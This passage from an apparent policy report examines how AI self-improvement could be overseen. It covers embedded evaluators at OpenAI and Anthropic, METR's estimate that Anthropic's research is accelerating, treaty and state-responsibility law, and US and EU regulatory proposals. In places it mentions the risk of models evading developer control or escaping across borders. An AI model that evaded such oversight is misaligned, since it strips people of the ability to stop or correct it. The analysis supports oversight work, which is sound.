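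OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publishing their findings. In September it published seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix problems before anyone publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use, but less sense for a finding that AI is speeding up research, since the company can keep extending the automation before the public hears about it.

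Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI, and METR took none from Anthropic for its autumn assessment, though both companies supply their evaluators with computing power. Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks its work looks much like a contract job for OpenAI, and cites a report by The Information that Goodfire turned down a possible purchase by OpenAI for more than $5 billion. But even an evaluator that takes no money needs the company's permission to return. Transluce hopes for broader access in early 2027, and OpenAI will decide whether to grant it.

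### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR's assessment of November 5 is the best test so far of what outside evaluators' access to a company can produce. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

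METR estimated that benchmark scores rose 1.9 times as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This figure comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI built to combine many benchmarks into one score. METR also considered other evidence in its overall estimate that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, and it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

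When METR included other developers' models in the analysis, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might understate how good its models were, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. The internal evidence mattered because an outsider with only public data could not easily have chosen between 1.4 and 1.9.

METR also guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called that substantially uncertain. Even doubling the pace of AI progress would require a much larger gain in the work of individual researchers. Cotra reasons that progress depends on both training compute and better methods, so if compute grows as before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labor and experiments. If these matter equally and computing power for experiments doesn't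 grow any faster, the gain in labor has to be the square of the gain in methods, or about four to nine times. Because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, she suggests the gain may now have to be about tenfold. Anthropic staff informally put it at about twelvefold.

### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic could redact any non-public information in the assessment, and it removed most of the key evidence to avoid helping competitors. Cotra reports that the missing material includes METR's reasons for thinking that AI is causing most of the continuing acceleration. Readers therefore have to trust METR on the finding that bears most directly on whether to let AI do more of the research.

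The assessment still has value despite the redactions. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, which they wouldn't know from a company's own report. In its companion review of the August risk report, METR also publicly contradicted Anthropic on whether the company might already have crossed its threshold in July.

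How much an outside evaluator adds to the credibility of a developer's approval depends on its access and its freedom to publish. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of the self-improvement steps a developer proposes are unsafe and the developer approves every step, so outsiders learn nothing from its approval. Now suppose an evaluator publicly objects to 80% of the unsafe steps and, by mistake, to 10% of the safe ones. A step it doesn't object to then has about a 5% chance of being unsafe. If the developer limits the evaluator's access so that it notices only 30% of the unsafe steps, that chance is about 16%. If the evaluator may not publish its objections, the public learns nothing from its silence, and the chance stays at 20%.

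Transluce's agreement comes close to that last case for the models that matter most here. Developers often use their strongest models for research before releasing them, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its unredacted findings do go to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. An objection would therefore reach people with some power to act on it, but the public might never learn of it.

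### Access and independence

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that several AI safety researchers thought the program fell far short of Altman's promise. Apollo's staff can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees "help you find your blind spots", which is hard if the company chooses which employees evaluators can talk to freely.

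Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators before the company fired him. He said OpenAI was quietly withdrawing its September promise, which he called an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. Transluce agrees that its access is not "employee-like", and plans to document how its working conditions compare with AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum.

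Some of the restrictions have a legitimate purpose. If Apollo could publish anything an employee mentioned in casual conversation, it might spread gossip or trade secrets, so OpenAI asks that either the company formally confirm such a statement or Apollo establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right as an essential part of the arrangement. A frightened employee may still say nothing to an evaluator who must tell the company about the conversation.

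METR has wider access at Anthropic, but SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is still a poor check because it has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of them. The rules for financial auditors would exclude people with such close personal ties.

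METR has twice criticized Anthropic's reasoning in public, which weakens the objection about social ties. Those ties also come partly from working in a small field, and an evaluator without them might know too little to spot a bad argument. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, similarly told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Hugging Face is itself discussing an evaluator role with Anthropic. Gyges is right about authority, though. METR criticized Anthropic while the risk was low, and nobody knows whether Anthropic would give it as much access if it were about to call a major training run unsafe.

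### Inspectors with a regulator behind them

Resident inspectors at American nuclear plants resemble embedded evaluators even more closely than the bank supervisors Amodei cites, at least in their access to the site. Federal rules give them "immediate unfettered access" equivalent to that of regular plant employees. They are government employees, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission chooses them and rotates them so that they don't become too attached to one plant. Industry fees fund much of the commission's work, but no operator can replace the inspectors at its plant or end their access.

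The commission can also act on what it learns. In 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after finding that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. Bank regulators have similar powers. In 2018, after a scandal over fake accounts at Wells Fargo, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its existing size, and the limit lasted seven years. An embedded evaluator who found something comparable at an AI developer could write a report and, at OpenAI, take the matter to a committee of the Foundation's board.

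Legal power is not enough if officials hesitate to use it. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not done enough to make the bank fix them. AI evaluators have an advantage over bank examiners. Examiners' findings are normally confidential, whereas METR can publish its conclusions and leave others to put pressure on the company.

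### An experiment with pollution auditors

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when auditors no longer depend on the firms they audit. The Indian state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Under this system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke, while independent measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit.

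The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. Roughly half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned the auditor at random and paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Technical staff from independent engineering institutions repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings, a process known as back-checking. In the second year, these auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

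Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, or a fifth of the typical variation between plants, and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

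The AI agreements include only part of this design. METR and Transluce refuse payment, which removes the most obvious pressure, but the developers still choose their evaluators, and no independent team routinely repeats the work. A central fund paid for by all the large developers would be easy to copy. Random assignment would be harder, because so few groups are qualified that METR already works at both companies. Back-checks may be the most practical addition. A second team with the same access could repeat part of METR's analysis, including the redacted part, and publish only whether it reached the same answer.

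The Gujarat audits differ from AI evaluations in two important ways. The Gujarat auditors reported to a regulator that could penalize or close a plant, so plants had a reason to clean up once the readings became accurate. The auditors also had a standard method of measurement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, so talk of "verifying" and "auditing" may be premature. A back-check can catch a false smokestack reading, but two teams can honestly disagree about whether a model is safe, and a third team may not settle the matter.

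### From evaluator to approver

An evaluator with complete access, secure funding and full freedom to publish would still only inform the company's decision. METR published its criticism of the February risk report only after Claude Opus 4.6 had come out, and expected Anthropic to revise the report in response. Nothing required the company to withdraw the model or limit its use in research while it revised the report.

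A developer could change this by writing into its policy that a certain step may not begin until the evaluator agrees, and by giving the evaluator control of a credential that the run needs. The evaluator would then have a real power of consent, though the company could take it back by rewriting the policy. A milder version would let the evaluator stop the step with a written objection until the board or a safety committee ruled on it. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce already provides a route to such a committee, but a complaint there doesn't stop any work.

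If evaluators could veto a project, employees might speak less openly to them, and the developer would have more reason to choose lenient ones. Six people would have to keep up with research that thousands of AI agents carry out. If they approved a run that later caused a disaster, the company could share the blame with a small non-profit that no voter or legislature had chosen. It may therefore be better for evaluators to supply the evidence and for a public authority to decide.

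Outside evaluators depend on the company's goodwill unless a law guarantees their access and prevents the developer from dismissing them for an unwelcome finding. Amodei included embedded evaluators in his November outline for legislation, alongside speed limits on self-improvement. Such a law would make evaluators harder to remove, but they would have the power to approve self-improvement only if it also barred the developer from proceeding without their agreement.

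## Could a company's internal approval satisfy an international prohibition?

A developer's internal approval could satisfy an international ban on unapproved AI self-improvement if the treaty accepts any human's approval, or if a state appoints the developer's committee as its official approver and takes responsibility for the committee's decisions. Otherwise, the company would also need permission from a government or an international body.

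No treaty yet contains such a ban. If one did, it would bind the states that joined it, not companies or AI systems. The red line that IDAIS proposed is worded as a limit on AI systems ("No AI system should be able to"), so a treaty would have to turn it into a duty for governments, such as a duty to forbid unapproved runs and punish violations. According to the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, a breach of international law remains a breach even if national law allows the conduct. A company's approval could therefore be legal under national law while its government was breaking the treaty.

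### When a company's decision counts as the state's

The Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility are not a treaty, but international courts often apply them. Under the articles, a state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, including courts, ministries and regional governments, but generally not for private conduct. Articles 5, 8 and 11 make exceptions for some private decisions.

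Under Article 5, a company acts for the state when it uses governmental authority that national law has given it. The International Law Commission gives the example of a railway company with police powers, whose policing counts as an act of the state but whose ticket sales do not. When Anthropic's chief executive approves a risk assessment under the company's voluntary policy, he is running a business, like the railway selling tickets. A law that only allowed developers to automate their research would not change this, because Article 5 applies only if the law specifically gives the company a public function. But if Congress appointed Anthropic's committee to license self-improvement, the committee's decisions would become acts of the United States. Under Article 7, the United States would be responsible for them even if the committee exceeded its powers.

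Article 8 covers private groups that act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control, and the control must extend to the particular operation. In the 1980s, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held the United States responsible for its own support of the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government, but not for everything the rebels did, although they depended heavily on American money. By the same reasoning, a defense contract or subsidized computing power would not make a developer's training run an act of the state. State ownership alone would not do so either, which matters for government-backed laboratories in China. An official order to start a particular run would make that run an act of the state.

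Under Article 11, a state can make private conduct its own afterwards by clearly acknowledging and adopting it. After militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, Ayatollah Khomeini announced that the occupation would continue, and other Iranian authorities complied. The ICJ held that the continuing occupation had become an act of Iran. Praise alone does not amount to adoption, so a training run would remain private even if a president congratulated the developer on the self-improved model. If the government took over the model and continued the work as a national program, it would probably be adopting at least the continued work.

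These rules determine who is responsible for an approval, not whether it complies with a treaty. Suppose a treaty required the approver to have no stake in the developer, but a state appointed the developer's own committee. The committee's approval would be the state's act, and the state would have broken the treaty by giving it.

### What a state owes when a company acts alone

A government still has duties when the dangerous decision is entirely private. In 1923, assassins on Greek territory killed the chairman and several members of an international commission marking the border with Albania. A group of jurists advised the League of Nations that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it has neglected to take all reasonable measures to prevent it and catch the criminals. Lawyers call this standard due diligence.

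Judges explained the standard in more detail in 2011, after the body that oversees seabed mining asked what duties states have when they sponsor private miners. According to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Renders Unanimous Advisory Opinion in Case No. 17* (2011), a sponsoring state must make its "best possible efforts" to ensure the miner obeys the rules. It must pass laws and take administrative measures, and a contract with the miner is not enough. The required level of care depends on the risk and can change over time. The state must also take a precautionary approach, which means it can't put off protective measures because of scientific uncertainty.

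The opinion concerns mining, but a court would probably reason similarly about a duty to prevent unapproved AI self-improvement. A government that relied on a developer's safety policy would have a weak case, because such a policy binds the company even less than a contract does and can be rewritten by the company. The government would need a law against unapproved runs, people to check compliance, and penalties. It would probably have to do more as AI took over more of the research.

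However, due diligence only requires a state to try. If a state had taken all the necessary measures and a developer secretly started a run, the state would not be liable for the damage. Even a careless state would be liable only if somebody proved that its carelessness had caused the damage, which could be difficult after a long chain of decisions by AI agents. The judges saw the same gap in seabed mining and suggested a trust fund for damage that the convention's liability rules do not cover.

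### Treaties that name the approver

In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for governments, while the United States wanted to let companies in. They compromised in Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which allows private activity but requires "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state. The state also bears international responsibility for what its companies do in space, whether or not it controlled them. This is stricter than the general rule on private conduct, but the Commission's articles let states agree on special rules.

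A space company's internal approval is therefore never enough. In January 2018, the American start-up Swarm Technologies launched four satellites on an Indian rocket. The US Federal Communications Commission had refused permission, partly because the satellites might be too small to track. Swarm later paid $900,000 to settle the case. Under Article VI, the United States was responsible for the satellites even though its regulator had refused to authorize them.

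Continuing supervision would suit AI self-improvement, because the agents' work can change a great deal after approval. But Article VI contains no safety standard, so each state decides how strict to be. A government that wanted its developers to win a race could authorize almost anything and still meet the authorization requirement.

Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a private company that wants to mine the seabed beyond national waters needs both a state's sponsorship and a contract with the International Seabed Authority, which acts on behalf of humankind. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011) explains that sponsorship exists because the convention binds only states, while the miners are subject to national law. A company's nationality does not commit its government to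 anything, so the government must decide whether to sponsor the company and may refuse.

If people or companies from one country control a miner from another, both countries must sponsor it. Applied to AI, this rule would require Google DeepMind to seek sponsorship from Britain, where it is based, and from the United States, the home of its parent company, Alphabet. A developer therefore couldn't avoid a strict government by placing its research in a subsidiary abroad. Each sponsor could be liable for all the damage their failures caused.

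Mining the international seabed requires approval from both a sponsoring state and the International Seabed Authority, but this system works only among states that have joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The United States never ratified the convention, and in April 2025 a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company applied to the US government for a permit to mine the international seabed without a contract from the Authority. An AI treaty would have the same weakness if a country with frontier developers stayed out.

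### Japan's scientific whaling

A dispute over whaling shows how judges treat a ban when each government may grant exceptions to its own nationals. The 1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling created a commission that can change the hunting rules by a three-quarters majority, but any government can opt out of a change by objecting. In 1982 the commission set all commercial catches at zero. Japan objected but withdrew its objection in 1986. The next season, Japan began a research program in the Antarctic, in which whalers killed more than 6,700 minke whales over 18 years.

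Japan relied on Article VIII of the convention, which lets any government permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", subject to whatever conditions it thinks fit. The commission's Scientific Committee, mainly scientists nominated by member states, reviews and comments on proposed permits before governments issue them. It can't block a permit, and when its members disagree, it generally doesn't adopt even the majority's view.

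In 2005 Japan replaced the program with a larger one, JARPA II, without waiting for the committee's final review of the first. The new permits covered about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpback whales a year. Japan issued them to the Institute of Cetacean Research, a foundation that had also run the earlier program.

Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice over whaling in 2010. The court's *Whaling in the Antarctic* records Japan's argument that the government issuing a permit was in the best position to evaluate its nationals' research, much as AI developers argue that they know their own systems best. Japan first argued that the judges should intervene only if its decision was arbitrary, plainly unreasonable or in bad faith. Near the end of the hearings, it accepted that the decision had to be objectively reasonable.

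The court held that whether the killing was for research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". Japan had to explain the objective basis for its permits, and the judges examined whether the program's design and conduct were reasonable for its stated aims. They did not rule on whether the science was valuable or whether officials had other motives.

JARPA II failed this test because of its scale. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 31 March 2014* (2014) notes that the program's target for minke whales was roughly double its predecessor's, although the two programs had similar aims. By Japan's own calculations, the targets for fin and humpback whales were too small to provide the information it wanted. The judges found no evidence that Japan had studied whether it could kill fewer whales using other methods. The whalers also fell far short of their targets,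 taking 103 minke whales in the 2012–13 season and no humpbacks in any season, yet Japan never revised the plan. The program had killed about 3,600 minke whales, but Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, neither related to the program's objectives.

By 12 votes to 4, the court decided that the permits did not qualify for the research exception. Japan had therefore broken the ban, even though the court also found, by 13 votes to 3, that it had met its duty to submit the program for scientific review. The court ordered Japan to revoke the permits and to issue no more for the program.

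The judgment did not end the hunt. In 2015 Japan launched a new Antarctic research program with a target of 333 minke whales a year, and it withdrew disputes over living marine resources from the court's jurisdiction. In December 2018 it announced that it would leave the convention. In *Whaling in Japan*, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan blames members for caring only about protecting whales and ignoring the convention's other aim, the orderly development of the whaling industry. Japan's withdrawal took effect on June 30, 2019, and it resumed commercial whaling the next day. AP reported that Japan limited the hunts to its own territorial waters and economic zone and ended its Antarctic expeditions. Australia therefore got much of what it wanted in the Southern Ocean, but the ban no longer bound Japan.

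An AI treaty with a similar exit clause would give other states about six months' warning, but automated AI research can advance a long way in that time, as it did at Anthropic in 2026. A state that left could also claim, like Japan, that it was confining the activity to its own territory. That claim would reassure its neighbors much less than Japan's, because an escaped AI system could cross borders.

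The judges in the whaling case didn't simply defer to the government that had granted the approvals, which is encouraging for anyone who wants courts to review them. But the judges could compare the program with the whaling exception's stated purpose, and "explicit human approval" includes no purpose. Judges could check whether a person had approved a training run, and perhaps whether that person understood it, but the phrase gives them no standard for deciding whether the approval was justified. A treaty could solve this by requiring the approver to have evidence that, for example, people could still stop the resulting system.

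Courts are also slow. Japan issued the first JARPA II permits more than eight years before the judgment. The ICJ could hear the case only because Australia and Japan had both accepted its general jurisdiction in advance. Neither the United States nor China currently does so, so an AI treaty would need its own clause sending disputes to a court or tribunal.

### Three ways to write the clause

Negotiators who start with the words "no AI system may improve itself without explicit human approval" could turn them into a duty for states in at least three ways.

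| Approver | Possible wording | Would a developer's committee satisfy it? | Who answers if a run starts without approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any responsible human | "Each party shall ensure that no AI system in its jurisdiction improves itself without the explicit approval of a responsible person." | Yes | The developer, under national law; the state only if it failed to take reasonable care |
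| The state's competent authority | "AI self-improvement shall require the explicit approval and continuing supervision of the party's competent authority. The party shall bear international responsibility for it." | Only if the state makes the committee its competent authority | The state, even if it took reasonable care; the developer, under national law |
| An international body | "Each party shall prevent AI self-improvement in its jurisdiction unless the International Authority has explicitly approved it." | No | The state, if it allowed the run or failed to take reasonable care; the developer, under national law or a contract with the Authority |

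A government could argue that "responsible person" excludes the developer's own staff. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, judges give a treaty's words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. If the purpose is to protect other countries, it makes little sense to let the party that profits from the risk approve it. But judges are reluctant to add conditions that negotiators left out. In the whaling case, Australia argued that "scientific research" had to meet four criteria, including peer review, and the International Court of Justice declined to read them into the convention. Lawyers could also point out that the negotiators of the space and seabed treaties named a public authority when they wanted one. A court would therefore probably accept approval by a developer's committee.

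Governments would find it hard to tighten the prohibition's wording later without the consent of the states it was meant to restrain. In the whaling case, Australia relied on whaling commission resolutions that discouraged lethal research, but the court did not treat them as an agreed interpretation of the convention, partly because Japan had not supported many of them.

The word "responsible" could still exclude the weakest approvals if the treaty defined it. The definition might require an approver who understands the planned run and can refuse it without risking their job. An engineer who clicked "approve" after reading a summary by AI agents would probably not qualify, but a committee of senior managers could.

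If the treaty named the state's competent authority, the committee's approval would normally be only a first step towards government approval. The authority could be regional or national. If California approved a run under powers the United States had given it, the United States would be responsible to other countries for the decision, because the International Law Commission treats regional governments as organs of the state. The sentence on international responsibility in the suggested clause follows the Outer Space Treaty. Without that sentence, the state would still be responsible for its authority's approvals, but it would be responsible for a run that a developer had hidden only if it had failed to take reasonable care.

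An international body would take the final decision away from both the company and its government, though some existing proposals do not go that far. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty requiring rigorous oversight of development above a set level of computing power, including audits of the models, their security and the developer's governance. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. Because this power only lets the network object, a developer might be able to start with only its own approval. To prevent that, the treaty would have to forbid the developer from starting until the network had agreed.

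If an international body approved a run that later caused a disaster, it might be hard to make anyone pay. The developer's government could say it had followed the treaty, and the developer might not have enough money. Negotiators would need to decide in advance whether the body, its member states or a compensation fund would cover the damage.

A government that wanted to leave decisions with companies could choose the competent-authority wording and then delegate the power. The US Federal Aviation Administration similarly authorizes Boeing employees to carry out some safety certification on its behalf, although Congress tightened the system in 2020 after two crashes of the company's 737 MAX. An AI committee with similar powers would need a law appointing it and setting the test it had to apply. The government would have to accept responsibility for the committee's mistakes, so it would have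 good reason to supervise the committee closely and keep the power to overrule it. Rival states could block the arrangement by copying a rule from the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, which requires states to keep the regulator effectively separate from organizations that promote or use nuclear energy.

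## What would a national regulator's consent add, and who has that power now?

A national regulator could forbid a developer from taking a self-improvement step, punish it for going ahead anyway, and hold its domestic competitors to the same rule. As of December 2026, no regulator in the United States or the European Union has to consent before a company lets AI do more of its research. The laws in force mostly make developers describe how they manage risk and report some of what they find. Proposals in Congress would let officials stop dangerous work, but the main ones would let developers start without permission.

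### What current law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and covers internal deployment. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from using its own models internally, and must send the state quarterly summaries of these internal risks. The framework must cover decisions to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that the law doesn't define the word. The law also doesn't specify which changes to a system a developer must disclose between summaries, although a company can change what its agents are allowed to do from week to week. The state receives the company's conclusions without the underlying test data and has no independent way to verify them.

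No California official can refuse a training run or bar a model from research. But SB 53 gives internal approval some legal weight. As Anthropic pointed out when it endorsed the bill, a company that breaks the commitments in its framework faces monetary penalties. The company still writes those commitments and can change them as long as it publishes its reasons.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, covers internal use in similar terms. Developers must register and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The legislature first passed a version that barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped this rule. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* classes all three states' laws as transparency legislation, so Illinois probably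 treats internal use much as the others do and leaves the decision to the company.

It is unclear whether the EU AI Act covers AI systems that a company uses only internally. The Act applies when a company places a system on the market or "puts it into service", which can mean supplying the system for its own use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Charlotte Stix and colleagues, argues that this covers internal deployment. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) calls it an open question. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company makes and uses solely for scientific research and development, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service. A developer could argue that agents working on its next model fall under both exemptions. Kwon and Casper consider the Article 2(6) exemption narrow, and a model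 that also writes a company's ordinary software would have trouble qualifying for it.

The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. Signatories therefore have to consider that ability when they assess their models, but they decide when a change is large enough to need a new assessment. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models, demand safeguards, and restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. A developer doesn't need the Commission's consent to begin a training run, and withdrawing a model from the European market would not stop the developer's AI agents from using it in California.

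China comes closest to requiring consent, but mainly for services offered to the public. Under its 2023 rules on generative AI, a company whose service could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithm. In practice, regulators use this process to decide which chatbots may launch. The rules exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China. Separate 2023 rules require ethics committees to review sensitive research and outside experts to review some high-risk projects again. The list of these projects includes highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with safety or health risks. It doesn't name automated AI research, though officials could perhaps interpret that category broadly enough to cover it.

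In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to ArcaMax. A developer can decline a review or ignore its result. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates frontier models, had no statutory basis at the time. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee approved a bill later that month to give it one.

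| Law | Does it reach internal deployment? | May an official refuse a step in automated research? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, though "extensively" has no definition | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes, with the same gap | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Probably | No |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Disputed | No, but the Commission can demand safeguards and restrict sales |
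| US executive order of June 2026 | Only if the developer agrees | No |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | No, unless the model also serves the public | No, but officials can keep a service from launching |

American officials can still stop a model by other means. In June 2026 the Trump administration sent Anthropic an export control directive, and the company took its Mythos and Fable 5 models offline for everyone. Export controls restrict which foreigners may receive a technology, so the government didn't have to show that the models were unsafe or explain what would make them safe. A national government therefore has more power over frontier AI than it has under the AI laws alone, but it has no procedure through which a developer can get a research step approved in advance.

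### The FRONTIER Act

The main bill before Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on July 23. In September it was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

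The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. It therefore directly covers automated AI research, which no American law in force does. The Secretary would first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on new findings. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

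This is a power to object, because a company could start any run until the Secretary intervened. A large developer would have to file a disclosure statement before developing a frontier model, but the statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. The Secretary would learn about dangers from the developer's own quarterly summaries and from licensed outside assessors, whom the largest developers would have to hire. The assessors would report at least every six months and have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours.

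Unless the Secretary chose otherwise, an order would also cover any later model trained in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs, weights or internal representations. This would make it harder for a company to escape the order by training a replacement. However, the order might not cover a later model trained on data from elsewhere using code that the restricted model wrote.

The bill is also poorly suited to self-improvement. It defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, through a weapon, an autonomous crime or a model that evades control. This definition doesn't include faster AI research, so the Secretary would have to connect a particular model to one of those disasters and show that the danger was "present or impending". But the danger in a self-improvement loop may build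 up over several generations of models, none of which poses an imminent risk when the company starts using it.

The bill covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. As training methods improve, developers need less computing power to build equally capable models, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* suggested a threshold of 10^25 operations.

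### What the companies have proposed

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft of a federal bill on October 16. The bill would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to issue the order, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the outside evaluators. The court would also have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't tell the court to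 weigh the harm of not blocking it.

The two bills could lead to opposite results on the same evidence. Suppose experts disagree about whether a model could escape its developer's control, and the evidence is evenly balanced. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would probably lose, because it has to convince a judge who does not have to defer to its experts. Under the FRONTIER Act, a court could overturn the Secretary's final order only if it was arbitrary or unlawful, so a reasonable decision to stop the work would probably survive. If the law instead required consent, the developer would have to make the case for starting, and the same evidence might not be enough.

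Hashim does credit Anthropic's draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and the risks of automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to revise the draft's language on overriding state laws. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said some of Amodei's ideas about pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether it could write them into law (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

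OpenAI's proposal of June 2026 would give officials less power to stop a model but require them to examine all of the most capable ones. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) annotates the proposal for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. CAISI would evaluate each such model before its public release and recommend safeguards, but it could not block the release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan calls this "a mandate whose failure mode is automatic permission" and suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead. For internal research, OpenAI proposes periodic assessments by outside assessors certified by CAISI, which would also only provide information.

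Amodei's outline comes nearest to regulating self-improvement as such. It came out on November 30 and met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. Amodei would let the government block risky training, and would make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Like the FDA's thirty-day wait before a drug trial, this would give officials time to examine the model and object. If they did nothing, the company could go ahead when the wait ended. A company that built two such models a year would wait a total of 120 to 180 days, though it could keep using its older models.

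| Proposal | Who must act to stop a step? | Who has the burden of proof? | What happens if officials do nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | The Secretary at the hearing; the developer, if it challenges a final order in court | The work goes ahead |
| Anthropic's October draft | Commerce and a federal court | Commerce | The work goes ahead |
| OpenAI's June blueprint | Nobody can | Nobody; the developer must publish its response to the findings | The developer may release the model after the deadline |
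| Amodei's November outline | The government, to block training | Congress would have to decide | The work goes ahead after the wait |

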